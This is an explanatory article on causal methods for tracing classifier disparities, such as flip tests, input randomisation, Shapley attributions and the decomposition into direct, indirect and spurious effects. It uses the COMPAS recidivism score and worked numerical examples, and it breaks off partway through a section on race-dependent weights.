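# Identifying the causal sources of discrimination in classifiers

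## The question and the causal tools it needs

A classifier is a procedure that assigns a case to a category based on a description of the case. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants, universities to sort candidates for admission, and courts to sort defendants by their risk of committing another crime. Sometimes a classifier gives a certain prediction, such as "high risk", to one group more often than to another. Researchers call the difference between the two rates a disparity. An analyst can measure a disparity with little more than counting. To work out which attributes produced it and by what route, the analyst also needs assumptions about cause and effect, which can't be derived from the counts alone.

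Much of the research uses the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and published them in 2016. In the tables of ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants have a medium or high score (5 or above), a disparity of 24 percentage points. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article published with the data, called the tool biased against Black people, but Northpointe disputed the analysis.

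### Three questions in one

An auditor who has to explain the 24-point disparity may ask which attribute drives it. That question could mean any of three things.

The question may be about the classifier's inputs, such as whether the score would fall if the record showed one prior conviction instead of five, with every other entry the same. Anyone who can run the program can answer this by changing that entry and comparing the scores, without knowing how the defendant came to have five convictions. Changing a defendant's race would apparently not change the COMPAS score, since ProPublica reported that Northpointe derives its scores from 137 questions and that race is not one of them. But one question is whether a parent ever went to jail, and an answer like that can act as a proxy, a variable that carries information about race and can stand in for it. Northpointe also keeps the calculation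 secret, so outsiders cannot run the test on the real formula.

Or they may be asking how race comes to affect the score, including through the social processes that produced the inputs. If police arrest Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct, then race affects a person's record and the record affects the score, even if the program never receives race as an input. Race does not affect age, but if the Black defendants in a county happen to be younger on average, and the tool gives young people higher scores, some of the gap comes from age. An auditor asking this question wants to know which causal paths lead from the protected attribute (the characteristic whose influence is in question) to the prediction, and how much of the gap comes from factors that are correlated with the attribute but not caused by it.

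The last possibility is to compare the classifier with the world it describes. In ProPublica's tables, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again within two years, a gap of 12 points. The gap in the scores is 24 points. The tool may have added the difference, though some of it may come from cutting a graded score into two classes. Arrests also depend on policing, so the 12-point gap is hardly a neutral baseline. Several analyses put the comparison in causal terms. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) compares the effects of race on actual reoffending with its effects on Northpointe's predictions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, separate the bias in the COMPAS data from the bias that a model adds. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks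 down, by causal path, the change from a real-world disparity to a generative model's disparity.

Asking where a disparity comes from can give three different answers for the same tool. Suppose the tool's only input is the number of prior convictions. Convictions are then the input responsible, since race is not an input. But if policing depends on race, race still affects the prediction through convictions. And if the predictions differ between racial groups exactly as much as later arrests do, the tool has added nothing to the gap. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, connect these distinctions with two American legal doctrines. Disparate treatment bars a decision-maker from using the protected attribute. Disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group unless a business need justifies them.

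### What the usual statistics measure

Write X for the group, Ŷ for the prediction and Y for what actually happened, with small letters for particular values. Two statistical criteria of fairness come up constantly:

- Demographic parity requires that both groups receive a given prediction at the same rate: P(ŷ | x1) = P(ŷ | x0).
- Equalized odds requires the same equality among people with the same actual outcome: P(ŷ | x1, y) = P(ŷ | x0, y) for every y.

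COMPAS violates both demographic parity and equalized odds in Broward County. It misses demographic parity by the 24 points above. It violates equalized odds because, among defendants who had no new arrest, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and acknowledged a limit of the criterion. They call it "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and prediction, that is, on a table of how often each combination of the three occurs. Demographic parity uses only group and prediction. Two classifiers that produce the same table therefore both pass or both fail, however differently they work. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, concludes that such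 criteria are useful for detecting a disparity but useless for explaining one, even with unlimited data. A larger sample makes the entries in the table more precise but gives no information about what caused them.

### A causal graph for the risk score

A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly influence the second. For the risk score, let X be race, Z age and sex, W prior convictions, Y a new arrest within two years, and Ŷ the prediction. Arrows run from X, Z and W to both Y and Ŷ. Race and age may also affect prior convictions, so arrows run from X and Z to W.

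Prior convictions are a mediator because race influences them and they influence the prediction. Age and sex are confounders, meaning they influence the prediction and are associated with race but not caused by it. The two-headed arrow in X ↔ Z represents that association, which comes from some unobserved factor behind both, perhaps the history of who moved to the county and when. Race and the prediction can therefore be connected directly (X → Ŷ), indirectly through the mediator (X → W → Ŷ), or spuriously through the confounders (X ↔ Z → Ŷ).

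The graph's assumptions are mostly in its missing arrows. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that an arrow allows for an influence, which may be zero, while a missing arrow rules it out. This graph has no arrow from race to age and none out of Ŷ. Leaving out arrows from Ŷ follows Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), whose *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* draws the predictor as a node with inputs and no effects. This is a simplification for a court, because a high score can keep someone in jail, where they have fewer chances to be arrested again.

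An effect is "direct" only relative to the variables in the graph. COMPAS takes account of schooling and employment, but this graph has no node for either. Any influence that race has on the score through schooling would therefore be counted as part of the arrow X → Ŷ. An analyst could then find a direct effect of race in a tool that never receives race as an input.

Plečko and Bareinboim call the general pattern the standard fairness model. It sorts the variables into a protected attribute, confounders, mediators and an outcome. The analyst does not have to specify how the confounders relate to one another, or how the mediators do, but must assume that no hidden factor connects the groups of variables, apart from the one behind X ↔ Z. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the model as the starting point for software that carries out the analysis.

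### Interventions and counterfactuals

A graph shows which variables may influence which, and leaves open by how much. A structural causal model fills that in. It consists of the observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors U, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. For the risk score the functions look like this:

```
X ← f_X(U_X)
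Z ← f_Z(U_Z)
W ← f_W(X, Z, U_W)
Y ← f_Y(X, Z, W, U_Y)
Ŷ ← f(X, Z, W)
```

The left-pointing arrow means assignment, so the right-hand side determines the left. The background factor U_W, for example, covers everything besides race, age and sex that affects a person's record, such as temperament, luck and neighbourhood. The two-headed arrow shows that U_X and U_Z are correlated. Together the background factors represent a particular person, and their values determine all the other variables. The last line is the classifier, the only function that a person wrote. The other functions describe processes in the world, and nobody knows them exactly.

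The intervention do(X = x1) replaces the equation for X with the constant x1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow that points into X. Intervening generally gives a different result from looking only at people who already belong to group x1. Those people differ from the others in age as well as race, so P(ŷ | x1) also reflects the difference in age. Under do(X = x1), the population keeps the ages it had, so P(ŷ | do(x1)) reflects only the effect of race, either directly or through convictions.

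Counterfactuals apply the same operation to an individual. For example, would this white defendant have received a high score had he been Black? The calculation has three steps: infer his background factors from his record, replace the equation for X, and recompute the prediction with the same background factors. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), Zhang and Bareinboim ask narrower questions about a white defendant who does not reoffend. They first change his race only along the arrow X → Ŷ, keeping his convictions, age and sex as they are. If the prediction changes, the direct path is active. They then leave his race unchanged and give him the convictions he would have had as a Black man.

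No dataset contains the answer to such a question, because nobody observes the same person under both values of X. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observed frequencies alone almost never determine counterfactual ones. An analyst therefore has to add assumptions, usually as a graph. A causal quantity is called identifiable when the graph and the data together determine it uniquely.

### Three classifiers with the same disparity

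Zhang and Bareinboim use a small example to show why these causal tools are necessary. Every variable is 0 or 1. X and Z always have the same value because they share a background factor, and W copies X. The first of three classifiers outputs X, the second outputs W, and the third outputs Z.

All three classifiers output 0 for everybody in group 0, since they have X = W = Z = 0, and 1 for everybody in group 1. The disparity is therefore 1 for each classifier, the largest possible. The false positive rates also differ by 1, because among people who do not reoffend, each classifier flags all of group 1 and none of group 0. Ŷ equals X for every person under all three classifiers, so the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction is the same for all three, and so is any statistic computed from it.

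Interventions distinguish the mechanisms. If we set X to 1 for a person from group 0, W also becomes 1 because it copies X, while Z stays at 0 because there is no causal path from X to Z. The table gives the predictions for this intervention and for a second one in which X changes but W is held at its original value.

| Classifier uses | Path from X to Ŷ | Disparity | Prediction after do(X = 1) | Prediction with X = 1, W kept at 0 |
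|---|---|---|---|---|
| X only | direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W only | indirect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z only | spurious | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Few people would judge the three classifiers alike if X is race, W is convictions and Z is age. The first discriminates directly by race, the second passes on whatever effect race had on people's conviction records, and the third sorts by age in a county where age and race happen to be correlated.

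The ambiguity can arise even without perfect copying, which is an extreme assumption. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. They prove that knowing the joint distribution of the attribute, the outcome and all the features is not enough, in general, to tell whether the attribute reaches the best possible predictor by a path that no resolving variable blocks. Their proof uses two different causal graphs that generate exactly the same data, a coincidence that a common assumption called faithfulness excludes. They argue that such coincidences arise naturally when someone designs a predictor.

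A gap in rates can have more than one causal explanation. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, that Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975, in which men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to be admitted. In Plečko and Bareinboim's simplified model, a woman applies to a science department with probability 0.5 and a man with probability 0.5 + λ. The university admits applicants with probability 0.1, plus α for men, plus β for science applicants, so the gap is α + λβ. The gap is 14 points if α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, in which case the university ignores sex, but also if α = 0.14 and λ = 0, in which case it directly favours men. Admission rates within each department would distinguish the two cases, because in the first, men and women who apply to the same department have equal chances. This test works only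 if no hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the admission decision, which is an assumption about the causal graph.

Records of this kind would not help with the three classifiers, because the columns for X, W and Z are identical. An auditor who can run the programs can instead invent a case that never occurs in the data, with X = 1 and W = Z = 0, and see which program returns a 1. Two more invented cases identify the other two programs. The auditor then knows which input each program uses, but still not whether race caused the convictions or is only correlated with them. That determines whether the disparity of the convictions-only tool is an effect of race.

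## Attributes as inputs: changing what the classifier sees

An auditor who can run a classifier can experiment on it by changing an entry in a record and comparing the predictions. This requires no causal graph of the outside world, because the experiment involves only the classifier's own equation, Ŷ ← f(X, Z, W), which the auditor can evaluate for any inputs. Several methods build on this experiment, and they differ in which records they use, what they measure, and how they divide the effect among inputs that act together.

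### Flipping one input

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a software tool that automates the experiment. Its "causal discrimination score" for race is the share of all possible records for which some change of race alone changes the prediction. The user lists the values each input can take, and Themis draws records uniformly at random from all the combinations, so it needs no real data. It tries the other values of race on each record and counts how often the prediction changes. After r records with a share p of changes, the margin of error is z√(p(1 − p)/r), where z depends on the desired confidence level. Themis stops once the margin is small enough. It also does not need to know the correct predictions, since it only compares the program's outputs with one another.

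Flipping an attribute can reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in group rates. Suppose a lender approves a random 30 percent of one racial group and the richest 30 percent of another. The approval rates are equal, but many applicants would get a different answer if they changed group. Galhotra and colleagues found something similar when they ran Themis on 20 classifiers trained on income and credit data. One was a decision tree for predicting income, designed to avoid discrimination by sex. Over the generated records, its rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet changing the sex entry reversed 11.27 percent of its predictions. With two sexes, those figures imply that about 5.9 percent of profiles get the better prediction only as one sex and about 5.4 percent only as the other, so the effects nearly cancel in the group rates. The same tree changed its prediction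 for 38.4 percent of records when Themis changed race.

Drawing records uniformly makes race independent of every other input, which is not true of any real county. A tool that uses only prior convictions would therefore score zero for race on both measures, however much convictions differ between the groups. Galhotra and colleagues were aware of this and define an "apparent" score, which an auditor computes on records representative of the people the software will judge. They mention Amazon's same-day delivery, which left out minority neighbourhoods although the software did not explicitly consider race. Their experiments did not measure the apparent score or use recidivism data.

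A related technique finds the smallest change to a person's record that would reverse the prediction. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) describes a measure called burden, the average size of that change in a group. If rejected women would need larger changes than rejected men to be accepted, the classifier places a heavier burden on women. Researchers call these altered records "counterfactual explanations", but the survey warns against confusing them with counterfactual fairness. The technique changes entries in a record without accounting for how the person's other characteristics would have turned out.

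### Randomising an input

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, start from the real population instead. They replace one input with a random draw from that input's distribution in the population and leave each person's other inputs alone. This breaks the link between the chosen input and everything else. If D is the disparity between two groups and D₋ᵢ is the disparity after randomising input i, the influence of i on the disparity is

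```
ι(i) = D − D₋ᵢ
```

The auditor still sorts people by their actual group, even when the randomised input is the group itself. Datta and colleagues give the example of a moving company that hires people who can lift heavy weights. Far more men than women can, so sex and hiring are correlated. If the program uses only lifting ability, randomising the sex entry changes nothing, so sex has zero influence, while randomising lifting ability removes the hiring gap between men and women.

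They tested the method on two datasets. For a model that predicts income from census data, randomising marital status reduced the gap between men and women by about 9 percentage points, compared with 7 points from randomising sex. The second model predicted whether young Americans had ever been arrested, using survey answers about their age, sex, race, region, smoking and drug use. Randomising race narrowed the racial gap by only about 1 point, while randomising drug history widened it by 8. The model's use of drug history was therefore reducing the gap, even though drug history is correlated with race. An auditor who assumed that every input correlated with race adds to the gap might have removed drug history and widened it.

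Changing inputs one at a time can miss their influence. If a classifier approves only people who are both old and rich, changing just the age or just the income of a young, poor applicant makes no difference, but changing both reverses the decision. This happens often with real classifiers. In the census data, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the prediction.

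### Sharing the disparity by Shapley values

The usual remedy comes from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a team's earnings among its players. It lets the players join one by one, pays each of them the amount by which the earnings rise on arrival, and averages over every possible order of arrival. For a classifier, the players are the n inputs and the "earnings" v(S) of a set of inputs S are the reduction in the disparity when the auditor randomises all of S together. The share of input i is

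```
φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is what i adds to them.

Suppose a tool with two inputs flags defendants who are young and have prior convictions. Group 1 makes up three quarters of the defendants. In group 1, 80 percent have convictions and 60 percent are young, and in group 0 both figures are 40 percent. Across both groups, 70 percent have convictions and 55 percent are young. Within each group, age and convictions are independent.

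| Inputs randomised | Flagged in group 1 | Flagged in group 0 | Disparity | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 |
| convictions | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| age | 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 | 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| both | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |

Convictions remove 18 points of the gap if they come first and 32 − 10 = 22 points if they come second. Age removes 10 points if it comes first and 32 − 18 = 14 if it comes second. Each input's share is the average of its two contributions:

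```
φ(convictions) = ½ × 0.18 + ½ × 0.22 = 0.20
φ(age)         = ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.14 = 0.12
```

The shares add up to the whole disparity of 32 points. An input that never changes anything gets zero, and two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and meets a few further conditions, which explains much of its popularity.

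Researchers have varied both the value function and the rule. Most explanation methods identify the inputs that contribute to a model's predictive power. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) instead adapts Shapley values to explain unfairness, because an attribute's importance for accuracy does not determine its importance for fairness. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2023) propose a "Fairness Influence Function" that attributes some of the bias to combinations of features, whereas Shapley values divide it all among individual features. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use Shapley values both to define and to explain unfairness, and add a statistical test that takes less computing time than repeated resampling. On census income data, they trace unfairness between the sexes to age, working hours and marital status. Datta and colleagues had earlier found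 that marital status was the most influential input in a model of such data.

A popular shortcut is to explain each person's score first and then compare the groups. SHAP, a software library for computing Shapley values, divides each person's score among the inputs. For each input, the auditor then subtracts one group's average share from the other's, and these differences add up to the gap in average scores. But *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) objects that equal averages are neither sufficient nor necessary for demographic parity. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.8 flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. Equal average shares are not necessary either, because the contributions of two inputs can differ between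 the groups and still cancel in the total.

### Why the inputs differ

In the example with two inputs, the 20 points for convictions are a causal finding about the program. They measure how much of the gap depends on its use of convictions in this population. They would be the same whether group 1 had more convictions because it committed more crimes, because police watched it more closely, or because clerks had made mistakes in its records. The experiment starts with the records as they are, so it cannot show what produced them.

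SHAP's documentation page *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* demonstrates this with simulated loans. In the simulation, men and women earn the same and are equally likely to default, but the records understate women's income. The trained model rates women as riskier, and the Shapley values correctly attribute the difference to reported income. The page notes that they would do so just as strongly if women really earned less. The lender should correct the records if they are wrong, but has to decide how to treat the difference in income if it is real.

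Proxies make this gap in the method more serious. Suppose a program receives neighbourhood but not race, and flags everyone in the north of the county, where 95 percent of group 1 and 5 percent of group 0 live. The disparity is 90 percentage points. There is no race entry to flip, so the causal discrimination score for race is zero. Randomising neighbourhood removes the disparity, so the method attributes all 90 points to neighbourhood. An auditor who checks only the protected attribute will clear the program, while one who checks every input will find the proxy. Neither auditor learns whether race affects where people live, for instance through discrimination by landlords, or is only correlated with it.

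The second difficulty arises when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose a program receives both postcode and school district, and the two always coincide. A program that uses only postcodes can then make the same predictions for every resident as one that uses only districts. Randomising the inputs still distinguishes the two programs, but only by creating impossible people who live in one postcode and belong to another's school district. It attributes the whole effect to whichever input the program came to use in training. If the developer removes that input and retrains the program, the new version can use the other input instead, leaving the disparity unchanged.

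Replacing inputs at random can produce impossible people, such as a husband who has never married. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) avoid this by changing the value function so that the missing inputs are filled in from people who share the known ones. When this method is applied to a disparity, v(S) is the gap in average predictions that remains when only the inputs in S are known. Postcode and district then get half the credit each, whichever one the program reads. A third copy of the same information would reduce each share to a third, so the credit depends on how many duplicates the developer included. In the census data, Frye and colleagues found that their model relied more directly on marital status than on relationship (an input with values such as "husband"), but the two had the same Shapley value under this method because they are so closely correlated.

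Zhang and Bareinboim's three classifiers each read only one of race, convictions and age, which had matching values within each record. Randomising inputs assigns the whole disparity to the input that the classifier reads. The version that respects correlations assigns a third to each input for all three classifiers, because any one input reveals the other two. This version describes the information in the data but no longer identifies what the classifier does with it.

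### Putting causes before effects

Frye and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to the equal treatment of all orders. If race influences convictions and convictions do not influence race, an explanation might reasonably consider race first. Their asymmetric Shapley values therefore replace the plain average over orders with a weighted one:

```
φᵢ = Σ  w(π) × [ v(inputs up to and including i in π) − v(inputs before i in π) ]
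```

Here π is an order of the inputs, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. With unequal weights, the shares still add up to the total, but interchangeable inputs can receive different shares. If the analyst gives weight only to orders that put known causes before their effects, a cause gets credit for everything it predicts through its effects. If the analyst puts effects first, a cause gets credit only for what it adds once the effects are known. The analyst doesn't need a full causal graph, because one known causal relation is enough to exclude some orders.

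Frye and colleagues explained the accuracy of a neural network that predicts income, first with equal weights and then with age, sex, native country and race ahead of everything else. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one (about 3 percentage points of accuracy). Sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and the second calculation gave it credit for that.

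They also ran a test on synthetic university admissions in which they knew whether the process was fair. Each record contained the applicant's gender, department and test score. Women mostly applied to the more competitive department and men to the other. In the fair version, gender affected admission only through the choice of department, and the university admitted 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women. In the unfair version, two thirds of men but only one third of women also had a referral that helped them get in. The records did not mention referrals. The rates there were 64 and 36 percent, so the size of the gap gave little hint of the difference. (The formulas in the paper's appendix would give women the higher rate, apparently because a minus sign is missing.)

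Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on each dataset and placed department before gender in every ordering of the inputs. Gender's value was then the accuracy it added once the department was known. This value was close to zero for the fair dataset and clearly positive for the unfair one. Ordinary Shapley values did not separate the two cases, because every input had a non-zero value in both.

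This check is useful, but it detects leftover information in gender without establishing how the information got there. In the unfair data, gender stood in for the missing referrals. It could also have stood in for any other unrecorded factor that differed between men and women, including one that gender did not cause. The same problem arises in the example with three identical columns. Suppose the analyst knows only that race comes before convictions. Three orders remain, with race first in two and age first in one. The first input in each order is assigned the whole disparity, so race gets two thirds of it and age one third. These shares are the same for all three programs, even the one that reads only age, where race has no effect on the prediction. Separating an effect of race from a correlation with it requires attribution to causal paths rather than to features.

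### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest response to a suspicious attribute is to delete it before training, which guarantees a flip test result of zero. But *Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), a law review article, cites COMPAS as a sign that a racial disparity can exist without race as an input. Datta and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained four kinds of model on the census and arrest data, each with and without sex as an input. Removing sex reduced its influence to zero in all eight comparisons, but the disparity between the sexes grew in four of them. It rose from 0.302 to 0.377 for the decision tree that predicts income and fell from 0.335 to 0.228 for the one that predicts arrests.

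Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, explain the mechanism with a loan example. Let s be an applicant's salary, n a measure of how wealthy the neighbourhood is, and x race, positive for white applicants and negative for others. Clerks have been setting interest rates by salary and race:

```
rate = b − s − x
```

Neighbourhood played no part in their decisions. Now a bank trains a linear model on those decisions without the race column. If salary is unrelated to race and neighbourhood, and n and x have a correlation of r, the best-fitting model is

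```
predicted rate = b − s − r·n
```

The model has learned to use neighbourhood, which the clerks ignored, because neighbourhood helps it reproduce their treatment of race. Grabowicz and colleagues call this induced discrimination. They compare it with redlining, in which American banks denied loans to people in certain areas and so to certain racial groups.

Deleting race from the model's inputs removes only part of the disparity. Let x be +1 for white applicants and −1 for an equal number of others, and scale n to a variance of 1. The clerks' rates differ by 2 between the groups. The average of n is r for white applicants and −r for the rest, so the model's rates differ by 2r². With a correlation of r = 0.8, deleting race leaves 1.28 of the original 2 points, or 64 percent. It also harms white applicants in poor neighbourhoods, who now pay more than the clerks would have charged them.

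The SHAP documentation shows the substitution in reverse. In another of its simulated loan datasets, the records miss some of the women's defaults, so the training data are biased by sex. A model without the sex column uses an irrelevant input, a score for purchases of "brand X", because it is correlated with sex. When the analyst adds sex to the model, all of the disparity attributed to the purchase score moves to sex, while the disparity caused by an error in women's job histories stays with job history. An auditor can therefore include a protected attribute temporarily to find its proxies. In the simulation, this also separates faulty outcomes from faulty inputs, but only because the men and women have the same true risk. In real data, the weight on sex could also reflect an actual difference in risk or a missing variable.

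Grabowicz and colleagues build their remedy on the same idea. They train the model with race included, then average its predictions over the population's distribution of race, so that everyone gets the same mixture:

```
f̂(s, n) = average over x′ of f(s, n, x′)
```

In the loan example this gives b − s minus a constant, and neighbourhood keeps its correct weight of zero. The method removes the direct influence of race but leaves in whatever influence the other inputs had. If discrimination has already lowered some people's salaries, the analyst has to correct salary first, which requires a judgement about the causes of salary.

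They tested the method on the Broward County data, using models that predict reoffending from demographics and criminal history. To make the bias more visible, they first deleted 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended. Their averaged model showed no influence of race and kept the influence of age and prior convictions, the two inputs most correlated with race, close to its level in the full model. Most competing methods achieved a smaller disparity between the groups, but they did so by using race directly or by changing the weight of age or convictions, and some lost considerable accuracy. Because of the deleted records, these results show how the training methods behave but do not estimate bias in Broward County. They also concern newly trained models, not Northpointe's score.

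Grabowicz and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can also manipulate influence measures such as SHAP so that they report no influence for a protected attribute that the model uses. This is possible because randomised records often look unlike real ones, which lets a program treat the two differently.

### When the auditor has only records

Outsiders cannot run COMPAS, so they cannot flip or randomise its inputs and have only a file of defendants and scores. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) treats each input like a medical treatment and estimates its effect on the output from observed pairs of inputs and outputs. It reweights the records so that people with different values of one input are alike in the others. This requires, among other assumptions, that no hidden variable affects both the input and the output, and that every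 value of the input can occur alongside every combination of the others. The first assumption is doubtful for COMPAS, because the published file lacks most of the 137 answers behind the scores. The second fails if two inputs always coincide.

*Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2019) presents an audit for classifiers whose inputs are unknown. The auditor chooses the features that make two people comparable and reweights the data until the racial groups have similar distributions of those features. A search algorithm then looks for the subgroup in which race and the prediction are still most strongly associated. In the Broward County data, the algorithm found a group of African-American defendants with little criminal history who were three times as likely to be rated at high risk of violent reoffending as similar defendants of other races.

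That is a large difference among people with similar records, although the search is designed to find the worst case. The defendants are similar in the features the auditor could see, but they may have given different answers about work, school or family, and Northpointe's program may have used those answers. Without the program or a reconstruction of its formula, the auditor cannot tell from the records which input raised the scores.

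## Direct, indirect and spurious sources of a disparity

To trace a disparity to causal paths, an analyst has to change race along one path while holding it fixed along the others. Sewall Wright traced effects along the arrows of linear models in the 1920s, and in 2001 Judea Pearl defined direct and indirect effects for models of any form. Pearl's two effects account for the total effect of an attribute, but a disparity also includes differences that come from confounders. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, added a third effect for the confounders and proved that the three together account for the whole disparity.

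Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with an imaginary lawsuit. A company hires only applicants with a high level of education. In this society education makes people less religious, so the company hires every non-believer and no believers. Religion has no effect on hiring, either directly or through the neighbourhoods where believers live. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated 5,000 applicants and found that the usual measures of total, direct and indirect effect were all close to zero, although the disparity was 100 percentage points. Using their new measure, they attributed the whole disparity to education.

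### Changing race along one path at a time

For the risk score, x0 stands for white defendants and x1 for Black defendants. The notation ŷ(x1) means a high score if a defendant is Black and has the convictions he would then have had, and W(x0) means the convictions he would have had as a white man. Nesting the second in the first gives the nested counterfactual ŷ(x1, W(x0)), which is a high score if race is "Black" along the direct path but the convictions are those the same man would have had if he were white. No real defendant can be in this scenario, but a structural causal model can compute the outcome by working out the convictions under x0 and then giving them to the classifier together with x1.

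The three effects are differences between such scenarios:

```
DE(x0→x1) = P(ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0) − P(ŷ(x0) | x0)
IE(x1→x0) = P(ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0) − P(ŷ(x1) | x0)
SE(x1→x0) = P(ŷ(x1) | x0) − P(ŷ(x1) | x1)
```

The group after the vertical bar is the one to which the defendants really belong. In words:

- The direct effect (DE) is the change in white defendants' rate of high scores if the classifier treated them as Black but their convictions stayed as they are.
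- The indirect effect (IE) also concerns white defendants, this time with the classifier treating them as Black throughout. It is the change in their rate if their convictions went from what they would have been, had they been Black, back to what they are.
- The spurious effect (SE) imagines that every defendant is Black. It is the rate among those who are really white minus the rate among those who are really Black. Any difference must come from age and the other confounders, because race is now the same for everyone.

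### The explanation formula and its proof

Zhang and Bareinboim call their result the causal explanation formula:

```
P(ŷ | x1) − P(ŷ | x0) = DE(x0→x1) − IE(x1→x0) − SE(x1→x0)
```

The proof adds two intermediate rates to the disparity and then subtracts them. One is the rate for white defendants when only the direct path changes, and the other is their rate when the convictions change as well.

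```
P(ŷ | x1) − P(ŷ | x0)
   =  [ P(ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0) − P(ŷ | x0) ]             DE(x0→x1)
    + [ P(ŷ(x1) | x0) − P(ŷ(x1, W(x0)) | x0) ]       − IE(x1→x0)
    + [ P(ŷ | x1) − P(ŷ(x1) | x0) ]                  − SE(x1→x0)
```

Each intermediate rate appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so both cancel. The argument uses only one causal fact, that setting a person's race to the value it already has changes nothing. This makes P(ŷ(x0) | x0) equal to P(ŷ | x0), and likewise for x1. The formula therefore holds for any classifier and any causal graph. The graph matters later, when the analyst estimates the intermediate rates.

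The indirect and spurious effects have minus signs because the proof goes from the white defendants' actual rate to the Black defendants' actual rate in steps, and each step starts where the previous one ended. After the first step, the classifier already treats the defendants as Black. The second step changes their convictions while the direct path stays at x1. Zhang and Bareinboim define an indirect effect as one that holds the direct path at its starting value, so the only indirect effect that fits starts from x1 and takes the convictions back to x0. This is the second step in reverse, so the formula subtracts it. The spurious effect has a minus sign for the same reason. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* reverses both signs when it reports results, so that a positive number always means a contribution to the gap. The figures below do the same.

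### A worked example

Suppose a county's records contain race (X), youth (Z = 1 for young defendants) and prior convictions (W = 1 for any). In group x0, 40 percent are young, and in group x1, 60 percent. The other probabilities are

```
P(W = 1) = 0.2 + 0.2x + 0.1z
P(Ŷ = 1) = 0.1 + 0.05x + 0.2z + 0.4w
```

In group x0, the share with convictions is 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the share with a high score is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.276. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

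| Scenario | Young | With convictions | High score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group x0 as it is | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.276 | |
| Group x0, treated as x1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.326 | +0.050 direct |
| Group x0, convictions also as under x1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.406 | +0.080 indirect |
| Group x1 as it is | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.454 | +0.048 spurious |

The disparity of 17.8 points splits into 5 direct, 8 indirect and 4.8 spurious. If an auditor randomised the convictions entry, as Datta and colleagues do, the gap would fall to 9 points, so the auditor would attribute 8.8 points to convictions. That is 0.8 more than the indirect effect, and the extra comes from age. Group x1 is younger, young defendants more often have convictions, and the tool penalises convictions. Randomising an input attributes to it every difference that passes through it, whereas the causal split separates the effect of race on convictions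 from the effect of age.

In a linear model like this one, each effect is a product of the numbers along its path, as in Wright's method. The direct effect is 0.05 and the indirect effect is 0.2 × 0.4. The spurious effect is the difference in youth, 0.2, multiplied by youth's total effect on the score, 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that in linear models the three effects add up to the disparity, with no need for reverse transitions.

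### When race changes the weight of a conviction

If the tool counts convictions more heavily against Black defendants, so that a record adds 0.5 instead of 0.4 to their probability of a high score, the formula gains a term, 0.1xw, and the gap grows to 22.4 points.

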